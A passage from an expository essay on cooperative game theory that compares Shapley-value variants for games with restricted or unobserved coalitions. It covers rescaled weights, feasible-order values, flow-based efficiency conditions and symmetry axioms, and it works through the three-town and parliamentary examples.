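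The second rule adds {1,3} to town 2's support, because the worth of all three towns together is known. It leaves the supports of towns 1 and 3 unchanged, because {1,3} is still unobserved. If e is the estimated worth of {1,3}, town 2 gets (14 − e)/3, as in the ordinary Shapley formula. For example, if e = 2, town 2 gets 4.

| Method | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero filling | 8/3 | 14/3 | 8/3 | 10 |
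| Dropping without rescaling | 17/6 | 4/3 | 17/6 | 7 |
| Rescaling, both worths known | 3.4 | 2 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| Rescaling, {1,3} estimated at 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |

Town 2 gets the least under the stricter rule and the most under the other, although both use the same known worths. Its largest contribution may be to {1,3}, where it connects two separate towns, and the stricter rule leaves out this contribution.

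The estimate e is for the worth of towns 1 and 3 together, but it affects only town 2's payoff, which falls as e rises. The payoffs add up to 10 only if e is 4.4, the worth that rescaling implicitly uses for that coalition.

The choice of support also determines whether a player gets anything for connecting others. In the earlier example, players 1 and 3 produce 6 if player 2 connects them, and every other coalition with a known worth produces nothing. Under the stricter rule, player 2 gets 0 and players 1 and 3 get 2.4 each. If the support includes {1,3} with an estimated worth of 0, player 2 gets 2, as under the Myerson value, and players 1 and 3 still get 2.4 each.

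### What happens when the support is small

If a player's support contains only one coalition, rescaling gives that coalition all the weight. Town 3's payoff would be 6, the amount it adds to the other two towns, if its support contained only {1,2}, but 1 if its support contained only the empty coalition. The difference comes entirely from which worths are available. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) points out that a value with all its weight on the coalition of everyone else is a leave-one-out score, a common measure in machine learning. Under rescaling, some players could receive such a score while others receive an average over many coalitions.

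Rescaling also shifts weight between coalition sizes. In a complete game, the coalitions of each size have a total weight of 1/n. After rescaling, each size's total weight is proportional to the fraction of its coalitions that remain in the player's support. Town 1 keeps the empty group, one of two single towns and the only pair, so the fractions are 1, 1/2 and 1, and the rescaled weights are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5.

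Dropping missing coalitions and rescaling the weights favours very small and very large coalitions. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so a coalition gets more weight when there are fewer others of its size. Suppose that in a ten-player game we know only what one player adds to the empty coalition and to one coalition of four others. There are 126 possible coalitions of four others and only one empty coalition, so rescaling gives the empty coalition a weight of 126/127 and the coalition of four a weight of 1/127. The player's payoff is then close to what the player earns alone, unless the player adds far more to the coalition of four.

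If a player's support is empty, K(i) is zero and the formula is undefined. Setting the payoff to zero would treat a player about whom nothing is known like one who is known to add nothing. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, avoid the problem by assuming that every player can form a coalition alone, so the empty group is in everyone's support.

### Rescaling within each size

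Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, describes the Shapley weights as a two-step lottery that first picks a coalition size, with each size equally likely, and then picks a coalition of that size that contains the player. In a complete game, this is equivalent to a random order of arrival. When coalitions are missing, one can run the lottery on the remaining sizes and coalitions, but this generally gives a different value from rescaling the weights.

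*Probabilistic values for simplicial complexes* (Martino, 2020) defines a Shapley value that averages a player's contributions to groups of each available size, then averages those averages. In the ten-player example, the empty group and the group of four each get a weight of 1/2. Group size now matters much less, but a single observation represents all 126 groups of four.

For the three towns, this method gives each outer town (1 + 3 + 6)/3 = 10/3. Town 2's support contains no coalition of two other towns, so only two sizes remain and the town gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The total is 26/3, slightly less than the total under the rescaled value. If a whole size is missing, its weight still has to go to the other sizes.

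Martino studies families in which every part of a feasible coalition is also feasible. The three-town game does not fit, because all three towns can cooperate but towns 1 and 3 cannot cooperate without town 2. In Martino's families, if any coalition is missing, so is the coalition of all players, and the payoffs cannot add up to v(N). Suppose that each town earns 1 alone and any two can cooperate to earn 4, but all three cannot cooperate. Each town then gets (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the average of what it earns alone and what it adds by joining another town. The payoffs total 6, which is half the sum of the pairs' worths, as in Martino's general formula. But the towns can earn only 5 at once, 4 from a pair and 1 from the remaining town.

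That formula applies if every player has the same number of available coalitions of each size. Martino admits that the condition on the total may seem artificial, but says the same is true of any efficiency condition.

Giving each size equal weight is easier to justify if the game is complete and the known coalitions are a random sample of it. The Shapley value averages a player's contributions within each coalition size, then averages the results across sizes. The sampled coalitions of a given size can be used to estimate the average for that size. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes a family of estimators that sort coalitions into groups and weight each group by its known probability instead of by how often it appears in the sample. One of these estimators groups coalitions by size. The argument fails if some coalitions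 are missing for a reason that also affects their worth, such as when players who work badly together avoid each other.

### Weber's probabilistic values

Both of these rules are probabilistic values, a class that Robert Weber introduced in the 1970s. In a probabilistic value, each player has a probability distribution over the coalitions they might join, and their payoff is their expected marginal contribution. Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, interprets these probabilities, which serve as the coalitions' weights, as the player's beliefs about which coalition will invite them to join.

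Weber derives this form for voting games, where every coalition either wins or loses, from two conditions:

- A player's value is between 0 and 1, and a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount.
- The value is a sum of fixed numbers, one for each coalition, with or without the player, and each number depends only on whether that coalition wins or loses.

Together, these conditions reduce the value to a weighted sum of marginal contributions. The weights cannot be negative. For any coalition T without player i, there is a game in which a coalition wins if it contains all of T and at least one other player. Player i turns a losing coalition into a winning one only by joining T itself, so the weight of T is i's value in this game, which is at least 0. The weights add up to 1 because a dictator, whose presence alone decides whether a coalition wins, must get 1.

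Martino shows that similar conditions lead to the same form when some coalitions are forbidden. If a player's value is linear, it depends only on the worths of the coalitions the player can join and of the coalitions formed by joining them. The weights sum to 1 if a player who always adds the same amount gets that amount, and they are non-negative if no player gets a negative payoff in a monotone game. According to *Flow methods for cooperative games with generalized coalition configuration* (2024), other researchers have characterised a broader class of values on restricted families by linearity and a payoff of zero for players who contribute nothing.

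These results support rescaling over dropping terms, because a town that adds 1 to every coalition should get 1, not 5/6. But they allow any probability distribution over a player's support, not just the rescaled weights. The case for those weights depends on assuming random arrival, and a different assumption, such as the two-step lottery, leads to different weights.

*Probabilistic values for games* (2009), the online edition of a chapter Weber published in 1988, distinguishes two uses of a value. If the aim is to divide a group's wealth fairly, the payoffs should add up to what the group can earn. If players are only assessing their own prospects, perhaps with private information, there is no reason to expect the assessments to add up to that total. The rescaled value fits the second use better, because 3.4, 2 and 3.4 add up to 8.8 and would leave 1.2 of the group's worth of 10 undivided.

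Conditioning separately for each player has a precedent in voting theory. *The Prediction value* (2013) describes two probabilistic values that Laruelle and Valenciano proposed in 2005. Both start from probabilities for how everyone votes, but one conditions on player i voting yes and the other on player i voting no. As with the rescaled value, every player's payoff comes from the same random process but is conditioned on a different event.

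Multiplying all the payoffs by a common factor so that they add up to v(N) would give the three towns about 3.86, 2.27 and 3.86. Weber objects to this rescaling because it combines different players' subjective probabilities, which he compares to "adding apples and oranges".

His example uses the Banzhaf value, which treats all coalitions that a player might join as equally likely. Winning takes 55 votes. Three major players have 40, 30 and 20 votes, and a large number k of minor players share the remaining 10. A minor player is decisive with a probability of about 1/√k, so the sum of the minor players' values grows like √k. After normalisation, the major players' shares approach zero as k increases. But if the largest player gives a few votes to the minor players, the major players' shares approach 1/3 each, so the largest player gains power by giving votes away. The players' beliefs about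 which coalition they will join are inconsistent with one another, and normalisation makes each player's share depend on everyone else's beliefs.

### Coalitions that are more or less likely

The rescaled value treats a coalition as either available or not. Pitz and Ferraz allow degrees in between by giving each coalition a cohesion, a non-negative number that measures how easily it can form. The weight of player i's contribution to C is proportional to

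p(C) × (cohesion of C ∪ {i})ᵇ

where the exponent b is a positive number that determines how strongly cohesion matters. One then divides by the sum of these products, separately for each player. If every cohesion is 0 or 1, the result is the rescaled value with the second kind of support, which depends only on the coalition that includes i. Every worth must be known or estimated.

In the three-town game, suppose {1,3} is worth 2 and has cohesion k, while all other coalitions have cohesion 1. With b = 1, each outer town gets (17 + k)/(5 + k). This is 3.4 when the pair cannot form (k = 0), about 3.18 when k = 1/2, and 3 when the pair forms as easily as any other coalition (k = 1). Town 2 gets 4 for every k, because the coalitions that include it all keep cohesion 1.

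Pitz and Ferraz apply the method to the five main parties in the German Bundestag elected in 2025. The cohesion of a coalition falls with the distance between its most left-wing and most right-wing members. With b = 1, and after scaling the values to add up to 1, the share of the conservative CDU/CSU rises from 0.400 under the ordinary Shapley value to 0.436. The shares of the centre-left SPD and the far-right AfD fall from 0.233 each to 0.229 and 0.222. The SPD's share falls less because it is closer to the CDU/CSU.

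Pitz and Ferraz divide by a sum over all coalition sizes, so cohesion can shift probability between sizes, not only within each size as they claim. If each of the three towns had cohesion 1 alone, each pair had 1/2 and all three together had 1/4, a town's weights for joining zero, one or two others would be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, instead of 1/3 each. In the Bundestag, larger coalitions tend to span a wider range of views, so the method also moves weight towards smaller ones.

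Pitz and Ferraz prove that their formula is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms. However, one axiom already requires each weight to be proportional to a size factor multiplied by a power of cohesion, and another requires the ordinary Shapley value when all cohesions are equal. They acknowledge that the first is a structural assumption that they do not derive from simpler principles. The theorem therefore gives readers little reason to prefer this formula if they doubt that size and cohesion should combine in this way.

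### Conditional probabilities that do add up

Conditioning can also give payoffs with the correct total. Ertemel (2026), in *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences*, applies it to the members of a coalition instead of to the coalitions that a player might join. Ertemel imagines someone who values holding each position in a game as if each coalition's dividend went entirely to one member, chosen at random. The members' probabilities of receiving the dividend add up to 1 in every coalition, but they need not be equal.

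Ertemel's main condition is that the probabilities in a smaller coalition must equal those in a larger one, given that the winner belongs to the smaller one. For example, if three players have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first two must have 3/5 and 2/5 when they share a dividend without the third, which keeps their odds at 3 to 2. If the probabilities are 0, 0 and 1, the condition does not restrict how the first two share a dividend, because neither has any chance of winning in the larger coalition.

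The weighted Shapley values are exactly the rules that satisfy this condition and Ertemel's background axioms. They divide each dividend in proportion to fixed player weights, and some players may have priority over others. Dehez attributes a closely related result to Derks, Haller and Peters (2000). Ertemel adds that comparisons between pairs can be enough to recover the whole rule. If both players in each pair get a positive share, the odds must multiply consistently. For example, odds of 3 to 2 between players 1 and 2 and 2 to 1 between players 2 and 3 require odds of 3 to 1 between players 1 and 3.

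If the three towns have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and {1,3} is worth 2, the payoffs are about 3.70, 4.13 and 2.17, which add up to 10. Every weighted Shapley value comes from one random order that all the players share, although some orders may be more likely than others.

The rescaled value fails at an earlier step, because the shares of a dividend need not add up to 1. A player's share is the probability, under the player's own condition, that all other members of the coalition arrive first. For the coalition of all three towns, this is 2/5 for each outer town and 0 for town 2, so only 4/5 of the dividend of 3 is distributed. For {1,2}, town 1's share is 3/5 and town 2's is 1/4, so 3/20 of the dividend of 2 is left over, as it is for {2,3}. The undistributed amounts are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to the gap between 8.8 and 10.

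## Averaging over the orders that pass only through feasible coalitions

The rescaled value leaves out different orders of arrival for different players, so its payoffs need not add up to v(N). The feasible-order value leaves out the same orders for everyone. An order is feasible if the players present at every step form a feasible coalition. The method treats all m feasible orders as equally likely and averages each player's marginal contributions over them:

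payoff of i = (1/m) × the sum over all feasible orders of (the worth just after i arrives − the worth just before)

In the three-town game, two of the six orders pass through {1,3}, so four remain.

| Feasible order | Town 1 adds | Town 2 adds | Town 3 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
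| Average | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Each row adds up to 10, so the averages do too.

Town 2 gets 2 under both methods, since its contribution is undefined in exactly the two orders that drop out. Each outer town gets 4 instead of 3.4, because its average no longer includes the 1 it adds when it arrives first in one of those orders.

The calculation does not use a worth for {1,3}, but its payoffs equal those from the ordinary Shapley formula with that worth set to 8. Myerson's method sets it to 2. If {1,3} could form but nobody has observed it, a worth of 8 is possible in a superadditive game but too high for a convex one.

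The method satisfies covariance, because a player who brings a fixed sum to every coalition adds it once in every order. It gives nothing to a player whose defined contributions are all zero. In the earlier example where players 1 and 3 produce 6 through player 2, the method gives 3 each to players 1 and 3 and nothing to player 2, whereas Myerson's value gives 2 to each of the three players.

A middle town can receive more than the towns at the ends. Moritani, Tanino and Tatsumi (2004), in *提携に制限のある協力ゲームの解に関する考察*, compare the two methods on the same line of three players, with worths of 0 for a single player, 60 for a pair and 72 for all three. The feasible-order payoffs are 21, 30 and 21, and the Myerson payoffs are 14, 44 and 14. The middle player never arrives last, but the last arrival adds only 12. The second arrival adds 60, and the middle player is second in half of the feasible orders.

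The feasible-order value also has an advantage in monotone games, where it never gives a negative payoff because no player's contribution is negative. Myerson's value can give a negative payoff. In another example from Moritani and colleagues, player 1 has links to players 2, 3 and 4, and players 3 and 4 are also linked. A single player is worth 9, a pair 10, three players 11 and all four 12. Players 2 and 3 are not linked, so in Myerson's game they are worth 9 + 9 = 18 together, more than all four players can earn. Player 1 lowers that total by connecting them, and receives −1/3. (The published figure is −1, but the worths in the example give −1/3.) The feasible-order value gives player 1 about 4.43.

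### Precedence constraints and hierarchical strength

The formula has appeared in several fields. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López trace it to work by Loehman and Whinston in 1976. *The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* (Faigle and Kern, 1992) studied it for players who cannot join a coalition until certain others belong to it, as an apprentice may be able to join only after an expert. If two coalitions respect such constraints, so do their union and their intersection.

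Symmetry helps little in these games, because swapping a player with one who must come earlier usually makes some feasible coalition infeasible. Faigle and Kern replace it with an axiom about hierarchical strength. A player's hierarchical strength in a coalition S is the share of feasible orders in which that player is the last member of S to arrive. The axiom requires the members' payoffs in the unanimity game of S to be proportional to their strengths. The other axioms in the characterisation are efficiency, linearity and the null player property (Algaba, van den Brink and Dietz, 2015, *Power Measures and Solutions for Games under Precedence Constraints*).

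The feasible-order value satisfies the new axiom because only the last member of S to arrive adds anything in the unanimity game of S. A member's expected contribution is therefore the probability that the member arrives last, which is the member's strength. Because the value is linear, it divides each coalition's dividend among its members in proportion to their strengths. If all orders are feasible, the strengths are equal and the value is the Shapley value.

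The same calculation works for the three towns, although a line is not a precedence constraint. Town 1 arrives after town 2 in three of the four feasible orders, so it gets 3/4 of the dividend of 2 from {1,2}. Town 2 never arrives last, so towns 1 and 3 each get half of the dividend of 3 from the full group. Including its own dividend of 1, town 1 gets 1 + 3/2 + 3/2 = 4, and town 2 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2. The R-value distributes the same dividends but splits each one equally.

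Ay, Polani and Virgo (2019), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, explain the emphasis on the last player to arrive by pointing out that this player decides whether the coalition forms. Lange and Grabisch (2009), in *Values on regular games under Kirchhoff's laws*, find the axiom hard to interpret and consider it merely combinatorial. One difficulty is that a player's strength in a coalition can depend on players outside it. Suppose player 2 must wait for player 1, while player 3 can arrive at any time. The feasible orders are 123, 132 and 312. Player 3 arrives after player 1 in two of them and so gets 2/3 of the dividend of {1,3}. Players 1 and 3 do not depend on each other, but player 1 tends to arrive before player 3 because player 1 must precede player 2, who is outside their coalition.

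Precedence can also mean that one player needs another's permission. Faigle and Kern compare their value with the permission value, which comes from a formally similar model. Under the permission value, a supervisor whose permission is necessary receives a share of what the workers then produce, whereas the feasible-order value credits a player who must come first only with what the group gains when that player joins.

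Crediting each player only with what it adds on arrival makes sense when the order reflects how things build on one another. Ay and colleagues use this method to divide the information that several inputs give about an output. Their players are sets of inputs, and a set can arrive only after all its subsets. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two random binary inputs is 1. Neither input alone gives any information about the output, but together they determine it, so the pair gets the whole bit. If both inputs are copies of the output, each gets half a bit and the pair gets nothing, because it adds nothing to what each input provides alone.

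### More general families of coalitions

*The Shapley value on convex geometries* (Bilbao and Edelman, 2000) extended Faigle and Kern's approach to a wider class of families. In a convex geometry, the intersection of any two feasible coalitions is feasible, and every feasible coalition other than N can add at least one player and remain feasible. The connected groups on a line form a convex geometry.

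One can calculate the value here without listing the orders one by one. The weight of player i's contribution to a coalition C is

(number of feasible ways to assemble C) × (number of feasible ways to complete C ∪ {i} to N) / m

For town 1, the weights are 1/4 for joining nobody, 1/4 for joining town 2 and 1/2 for joining both other towns. The last weight is twice the others because towns 2 and 3 can join in either order.

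One of Bilbao and Edelman's sets of axioms, which Moritani and colleagues reproduce, contains a chain axiom in place of symmetry. It applies to games in which one coalition S has worth 1 and all others, including larger ones, have worth 0. Each member who could leave S without making the rest infeasible must receive a payoff proportional to the number of orders in which the rest can assemble. In the four-player network above, let S be all four players. The others can assemble in six orders without player 2, and in four without player 3 or without player 4. Player 2 therefore gets 3/7 and players 3 and 4 get 2/7 each. Player 1 gets nothing, because the others would not be connected without player 1.

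Lange and Grabisch see no good reason to require that the intersection of two feasible coalitions be feasible, and many networks violate this condition. If four players form a ring, {1,2,3} and {1,3,4} are both connected, but their intersection {1,3} is not. Lange and Grabisch instead study regular set systems, in which two nested feasible coalitions with no feasible coalition between them always differ by exactly one player. Any feasible coalition can then grow one player at a time, through feasible coalitions, until it includes everyone. The connected groups of any connected graph form a regular set system, and they show that the earlier definitions of the value still work for such systems.

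Lange and Grabisch treat the feasible coalitions as junctions in an electrical network, with an identical resistor for every step that adds one player. One unit of current flows from the empty group to N, and the current through each resistor is the weight of the corresponding contribution. In a complete game this produces the Shapley weights. On the line of three towns, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 get probabilities of 0.3 each and the other two feasible orders get 0.2 each, so the payoffs are 3.9, 2.2 and 3.9. The feasible orders are therefore not equally likely under this value, although Calvo and Gutiérrez-López count Lange and Grabisch among those who treat them as such. On some families the current flows backwards through a resistor, which makes a weight negative, so a player can lose by contributing more.

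### Parties on a political spectrum

Álvarez-Mozos, Hellman and Winter (2013), in *Spectrum value for coalitional games*, apply the method to parliaments. They place the parties on a line from left to right and allow only coalitions without gaps. The last party to arrive must be at one of the two ends of the line, the party before it at one of the two ends of the remaining parties, and so on. There are two choices at each step until one party is left, so n parties have 2ⁿ⁻¹ feasible orders.

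Suppose seven parties have one vote each. The ordinary Shapley value gives each party 1/7 whatever majority is required, but the spectrum value depends strongly on that majority.

| Votes needed | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 | Party 5 | Party 6 | Party 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 2/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
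| 6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Under a simple majority, the strongest parties are the moderates, about halfway between the centre and the extremes. The central party can cast the deciding vote only after all three parties on one side of it have joined. As the required majority grows, power shifts towards the extremes. Under unanimity the two extreme parties share all of it, and the five parties between them get nothing only because they can never join last. Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues find this result plausible because extreme parties usually make the most of a veto, but every party has a veto under unanimity.

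Their main application is the Israeli parliament of the 1980s, when one issue, the conflict with the Arab states and the Palestinians, dominated politics. A government needed 61 of 120 seats. Hadash, on the far left, won four seats in 1981. So did the religious party Agudah, which they place in the centre because it would work with either side. The Shapley value gives each party about 7.0% of the power. The spectrum value gives Agudah 7.8% and Hadash nothing, because Hadash could never turn a connected minority into a majority. Agudah then joined the government, a connected coalition led by the right-wing Likud.

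Hadash again won four seats in 1984, but its spectrum value rose to 7.4%. The four parties next to it now had 57 seats, so Hadash could bring them to exactly 61. The model forbids only coalitions with gaps, so it allowed this one, although Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues add that public opinion ruled out such a government. They set this part of the result aside.

A single line also cannot represent parties that are close on one issue and far apart on another. Hellman and Peretz therefore replace the line with a general graph, and *Voting power on a graph connected political space* does the same.

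### When no order is feasible

A feasible order passes through one feasible coalition of every size and ends with N. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López point out that many restrictions leave no such order. If two players are incompatible, N cannot form. If a job needs a team of fixed size, as in sport, no smaller group can form. In a pure bargaining problem with three or more players, only single players and the full group can reach agreements, so a second player cannot join the first. The R-value is defined in all these cases. For example, if the three towns can only act alone or all together, each gets 10/3.

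Gaps in the data can have the same effect. In the games Willson studied, nobody knows the worth of any coalition of certain sizes, so every order passes through a coalition whose worth is unknown. Even when some orders remain, the method may ignore known worths. Hellman and Peretz describe a five-player family in which {2,3}, {2,3,4} and {2,3,4,5} are feasible but the only feasible order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. None of these three coalitions occurs in that order, so their worths don't affect the payoffs. They also consider sequences in which players can leave as well as join, which extends the method to some other families.

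Koshevoy and Talman (2014), in *Solution concepts for games with general coalitional structure*, replace orders with nested families of feasible coalitions. For any two coalitions in a family, either one contains the other or they are disjoint, and the union of disjoint coalitions is not feasible. A family that cannot be enlarged describes a way to build the full group, in which separate groups may form before a player connects them. That player's contribution is the worth of the connected group minus the worths of the groups that the player connected.

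The three towns have five such families. Four match the feasible orders. In the fifth, towns 1 and 3 are separate until town 2 connects them and adds 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. Averaging over all five gives payoffs of 3.4, 3.2 and 3.4. The Myerson value counts the fifth family twice, once for each order in which town 2 arrives last, which gives 3, 4 and 3.

Koshevoy and Talman also propose averages over only some of the families. One of these agrees with the average tree solution on graphs. For the three towns, it averages over the fifth family and the two orders that run from one end of the line to the other, which gives payoffs of 8/3, 14/3 and 8/3. The choice of families therefore matters as much as the decision to allow separate groups.

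In the bargaining problem, two towns stand alone and the third completes the full group. Averaging over which town comes third gives each town 10/3, as the R-value does. When players are incompatible, Koshevoy and Talman enlarge the family until overlapping feasible coalitions have a feasible union, and they extend v to the added coalitions. The method thus gives an answer for any family, but for some families it has to fill in missing worths again.

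### The expert worker and the hub of a star

The strongest objections to the feasible-order value concern players who are indispensable to the others. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López describe an expert, player 1, and two apprentices. The apprentices produce nothing without the expert, who produces 1 alone, 3 with one apprentice, and 4 with both. If every coalition can form, the Shapley value gives the expert 8/3 and each apprentice 2/3.

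A regulator then forbids apprentices to work without the expert. This removes only coalitions that were worth nothing, but it leaves two feasible orders, and the expert comes first in both. The expert's payoff falls to 1 and each apprentice's rises to 3/2. The four excluded orders are those in which the expert joined after at least one apprentice and added 3 or 4.

In the harbour example, the outer regions save nothing together, yet forbidding their coalition changes the payoffs from 2, 3 and 2 to 3, 1 and 3. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López conclude that the method strengthens players by taking away their options, which they regard as counterintuitive. They prefer the R-value, which leaves the payoffs unchanged in both examples.

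They also argue that the examples reflect a general pattern. Suppose that, in a monotone game, a group produces nothing without outsiders, and all coalitions made up only of its members are forbidden. If there is one outsider, this restriction cannot lower any member's payoff under the feasible-order value. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López state the result for any number of outsiders, but it can fail with two. For example, suppose a coalition of five players wins if it contains players 1, 2 and 3 and at least one of players 4 and 5. Forbidding all coalitions within {2,3,5}, with players 1 and 4 as the outsiders, lowers player 5's payoff from 1/20 to 1/24.

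The expert's low payoff is reasonable if the group forms one person at a time and pays each newcomer for what that person adds. It is hard to defend if the players bargain beforehand, because the expert could then threaten not to start. The calculation does not include this threat, even though carrying it out would leave the apprentices with nothing.

Hellman and Peretz, who support the general approach, found an even more extreme case. It again uses a star with a hub and four outer players, and any connected group of three or more wins. No group can win without the hub, but the hub always arrives first or second, and the third player to arrive completes the winning group. So each outer player gets 1/4 and the hub gets 0. The Myerson value would give the hub 3/5 and each outer player 1/10.

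Giving the orders unequal probabilities would not increase the hub's share. The hub can join only the empty group or a single outer player, because two outer players are not connected without it. Neither group wins once the hub joins, so the hub gets nothing under any rule that gives zero to players whose defined contributions are all zero.

Hellman and Peretz explain the result by the difference between joining and leaving. In a complete game, a player's average gain from joining coalitions equals the average loss from leaving them, so either can measure the player's contribution. In the star, the hub can join a small group but cannot leave a large one, because the players left behind would not be a feasible coalition. The average therefore omits the loss that the hub's departure would cause. Each gain that the method records still equals the loss from undoing the same step, but the hub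 of this star never arrives last, whereas every player in a complete game is as likely to arrive last as first.

This imbalance also affects which links players would want. If towns 1 and 3 build a direct link and are worth 4 together, all six orders become feasible. Their payoffs then fall from 4 to 10/3 each under the feasible-order value, but rise from 3 to 10/3 each under the Myerson value. Under the feasible-order value, the two towns would benefit from the link only if it made them worth more than 8 together.

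A new link can even help one of the players it joins and hurt the other. Moritani and colleagues consider four players on a line in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, where one player is worth 0, two are worth 60, three are worth 96 and all four are worth 108. Adding a link between players 1 and 3 lowers player 1's payoff from 31.5 to about 30.9 and raises player 3's from 22.5 to about 26.6, so the feasible-order value violates Myerson's fairness axiom.

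## Which weights preserve efficiency and symmetry

The rescaled value and the feasible-order value both give each player a weighted sum of that player's defined marginal contributions. In the three-town game they use the same nine contributions, but the payoffs add up to 8.8 under one and 10 under the other, so the difference must come from the weights. Hellman and Peretz determine which weights satisfy each of Shapley's axioms, for any family of feasible coalitions that includes the coalition of all players.

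### What each axiom requires

They begin with linearity and the null player axiom. By linearity, player i's payoff is a sum of the given worths, each multiplied by a fixed number. Suppose that i can join a coalition C, and consider a game in which C and C ∪ {i} have worth 1 and all other coalitions have worth 0. Player i adds nothing to any coalition in this game and must get 0, so the numbers attached to these two worths cancel out. A coalition that i can neither join nor leave has no effect on i's payoff, for a similar reason. What remains is

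payoff of i = Σ pᵢ(C) × (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

where the sum runs over all C for which both coalitions are feasible. At this stage the weights pᵢ(C) can be any numbers, including negative ones. The three-town game has nine of them, three for each town.

The next two axioms restrict these weights as they did in Martino's result. Under the dummy axiom, a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount. A rule satisfies this axiom if and only if each player's weights add up to 1.

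A rule is monotonic (nobody gets a negative payoff in a monotone game) if and only if no weight is negative. Lange and Grabisch show that, given linearity and the null player axiom, the weights are non-negative if and only if raising the worth of one coalition, with all others unchanged, never lowers its members' payoffs. The R-value, which violates the null player axiom, can violate this condition too. In the five-player example where players 1 and 2 were better off without their own coalition, each extra unit of worth for {1,2} lowers each of their payoffs by 0.1.

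The rescaled value therefore satisfies linearity, the null player axiom, the dummy axiom and monotonicity. Each of these can be checked one player at a time, unlike efficiency, which links the weights of different players.

### Efficiency as a flow

Picture the feasible coalitions as points in a network, with an arrow for each way in which one player can join a coalition. Each arrow carries the weight of that player's contribution. When we add up all the payoffs, the worth of a coalition S counts positively for every arrow that enters S and negatively for every arrow that leaves it:

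sum of payoffs = Σ (weight entering S − weight leaving S) × v(S)

The players' total payoff equals v(N) in every game if and only if the total weight entering each coalition between the empty coalition and N equals the total weight leaving it, and the total weight entering N is 1. Weights with this property form a unit flow. Lange and Grabisch had already proved the condition for their regular set systems, where it corresponds to the law that the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it.

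In the three-town game, the rescaled weights do not form a flow. Each outer town's weights are 0.4 for joining nobody, 0.2 for joining town 2 and 0.4 for joining both other towns. Town 2's weights are 0.5 for joining nobody and 0.25 for joining each neighbour alone.

| Coalition | Rescaled weight entering | Rescaled weight leaving | Gap | Worth | Gap × worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
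| {2} | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| {3} | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| {1,2} | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| {2,3} | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |
| {1,2,3} | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 10 | 8.00 |
| Total | | | | | 8.80 |

The last column adds up to the total payoff of 8.8. The last row contributes only 8 of the 10 units that the towns can earn together, and the gaps at the smaller coalitions add 0.8. These gaps also make the total depend on worths that should only affect how the towns divide it. If town 1 alone were worth one unit more, the total payoff would rise by 0.15, although the towns would still have only 10 units to share.

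For any worths on this line, the amount that the rescaled value leaves undivided is

0.05 × (v(N) − v({1,2}) − v({3})) + 0.05 × (v(N) − v({2,3}) − v({1})) + 0.1 × (v(N) − v({1}) − v({2}) − v({3}))

Each bracket is a gain from cooperation, so the shortfall is zero if cooperation brings no gain and never negative in a superadditive game. In other games, the payoffs can add up to more than the grand coalition's worth. For example, if every coalition has worth 1, they add up to 1.3.

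The feasible-order weights pass the test. Each outer town has weights of 1/4 for joining the empty group, 1/4 for joining town 2 and 1/2 for joining the other two towns. Town 2 has weights of 1/2 for joining the empty group and 1/4 for joining each outer town. A weight of 1/4 therefore enters and leaves {1} and {3}, a weight of 1/2 enters and leaves {2} and each feasible pair, and a weight of 1 arrives at the full group. The feasible-order weights pass for every family with at least one feasible order, because each of the m feasible orders carries a weight of 1/m along a path from the empty group to N.

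Hellman and Peretz also prove a converse. Any unit flow without negative weights is a mixture of such paths. A rule that satisfies linearity, the null player axiom, monotonicity and efficiency must therefore average contributions over a random feasible order that all players share, although some orders may be more likely than others.

A unit flow also guarantees the dummy axiom. *Flow methods for cooperative games with generalized coalition configuration* uses the standard fact that the same total flow crosses any boundary between the start and end of a network. Only player i's arrows cross the boundary between the coalitions without i and those with i, so i's weights add up to 1. The rescaled value satisfies the axiom even though its weights do not form a unit flow, so the converse is false.

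The same method works when the coalition of all players is missing, so there is no v(N) to divide. *Efficiency Axioms for simplicial complexes* (2020) lets the payoffs add up to any chosen combination of the feasible worths and determines which rules produce that total. The gap at each coalition must equal its coefficient in the combination. In the earlier example, where any two towns can cooperate but all three cannot, Martino's rule has a weight of 1/2 entering and leaving each single town, and 1/2 entering each pair with none leaving. The gap is therefore 0 for each single town and 1/2 for each pair, so the payoffs add up to half the sum of the pairs' worths.

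### Three meanings of symmetry

Symmetry requires that players with the same role get the same payoff. When coalitions are missing, "the same role" can mean at least three things:

- Interchangeable worths: replacing one player with the other never changes the worth of a coalition, as long as both versions are feasible.
- Relabelling: we can rename the players so that one takes the other's place, while the family of feasible coalitions and all their worths stay the same.
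- Shared contributions: the two players add the same amount to every coalition that both can join.

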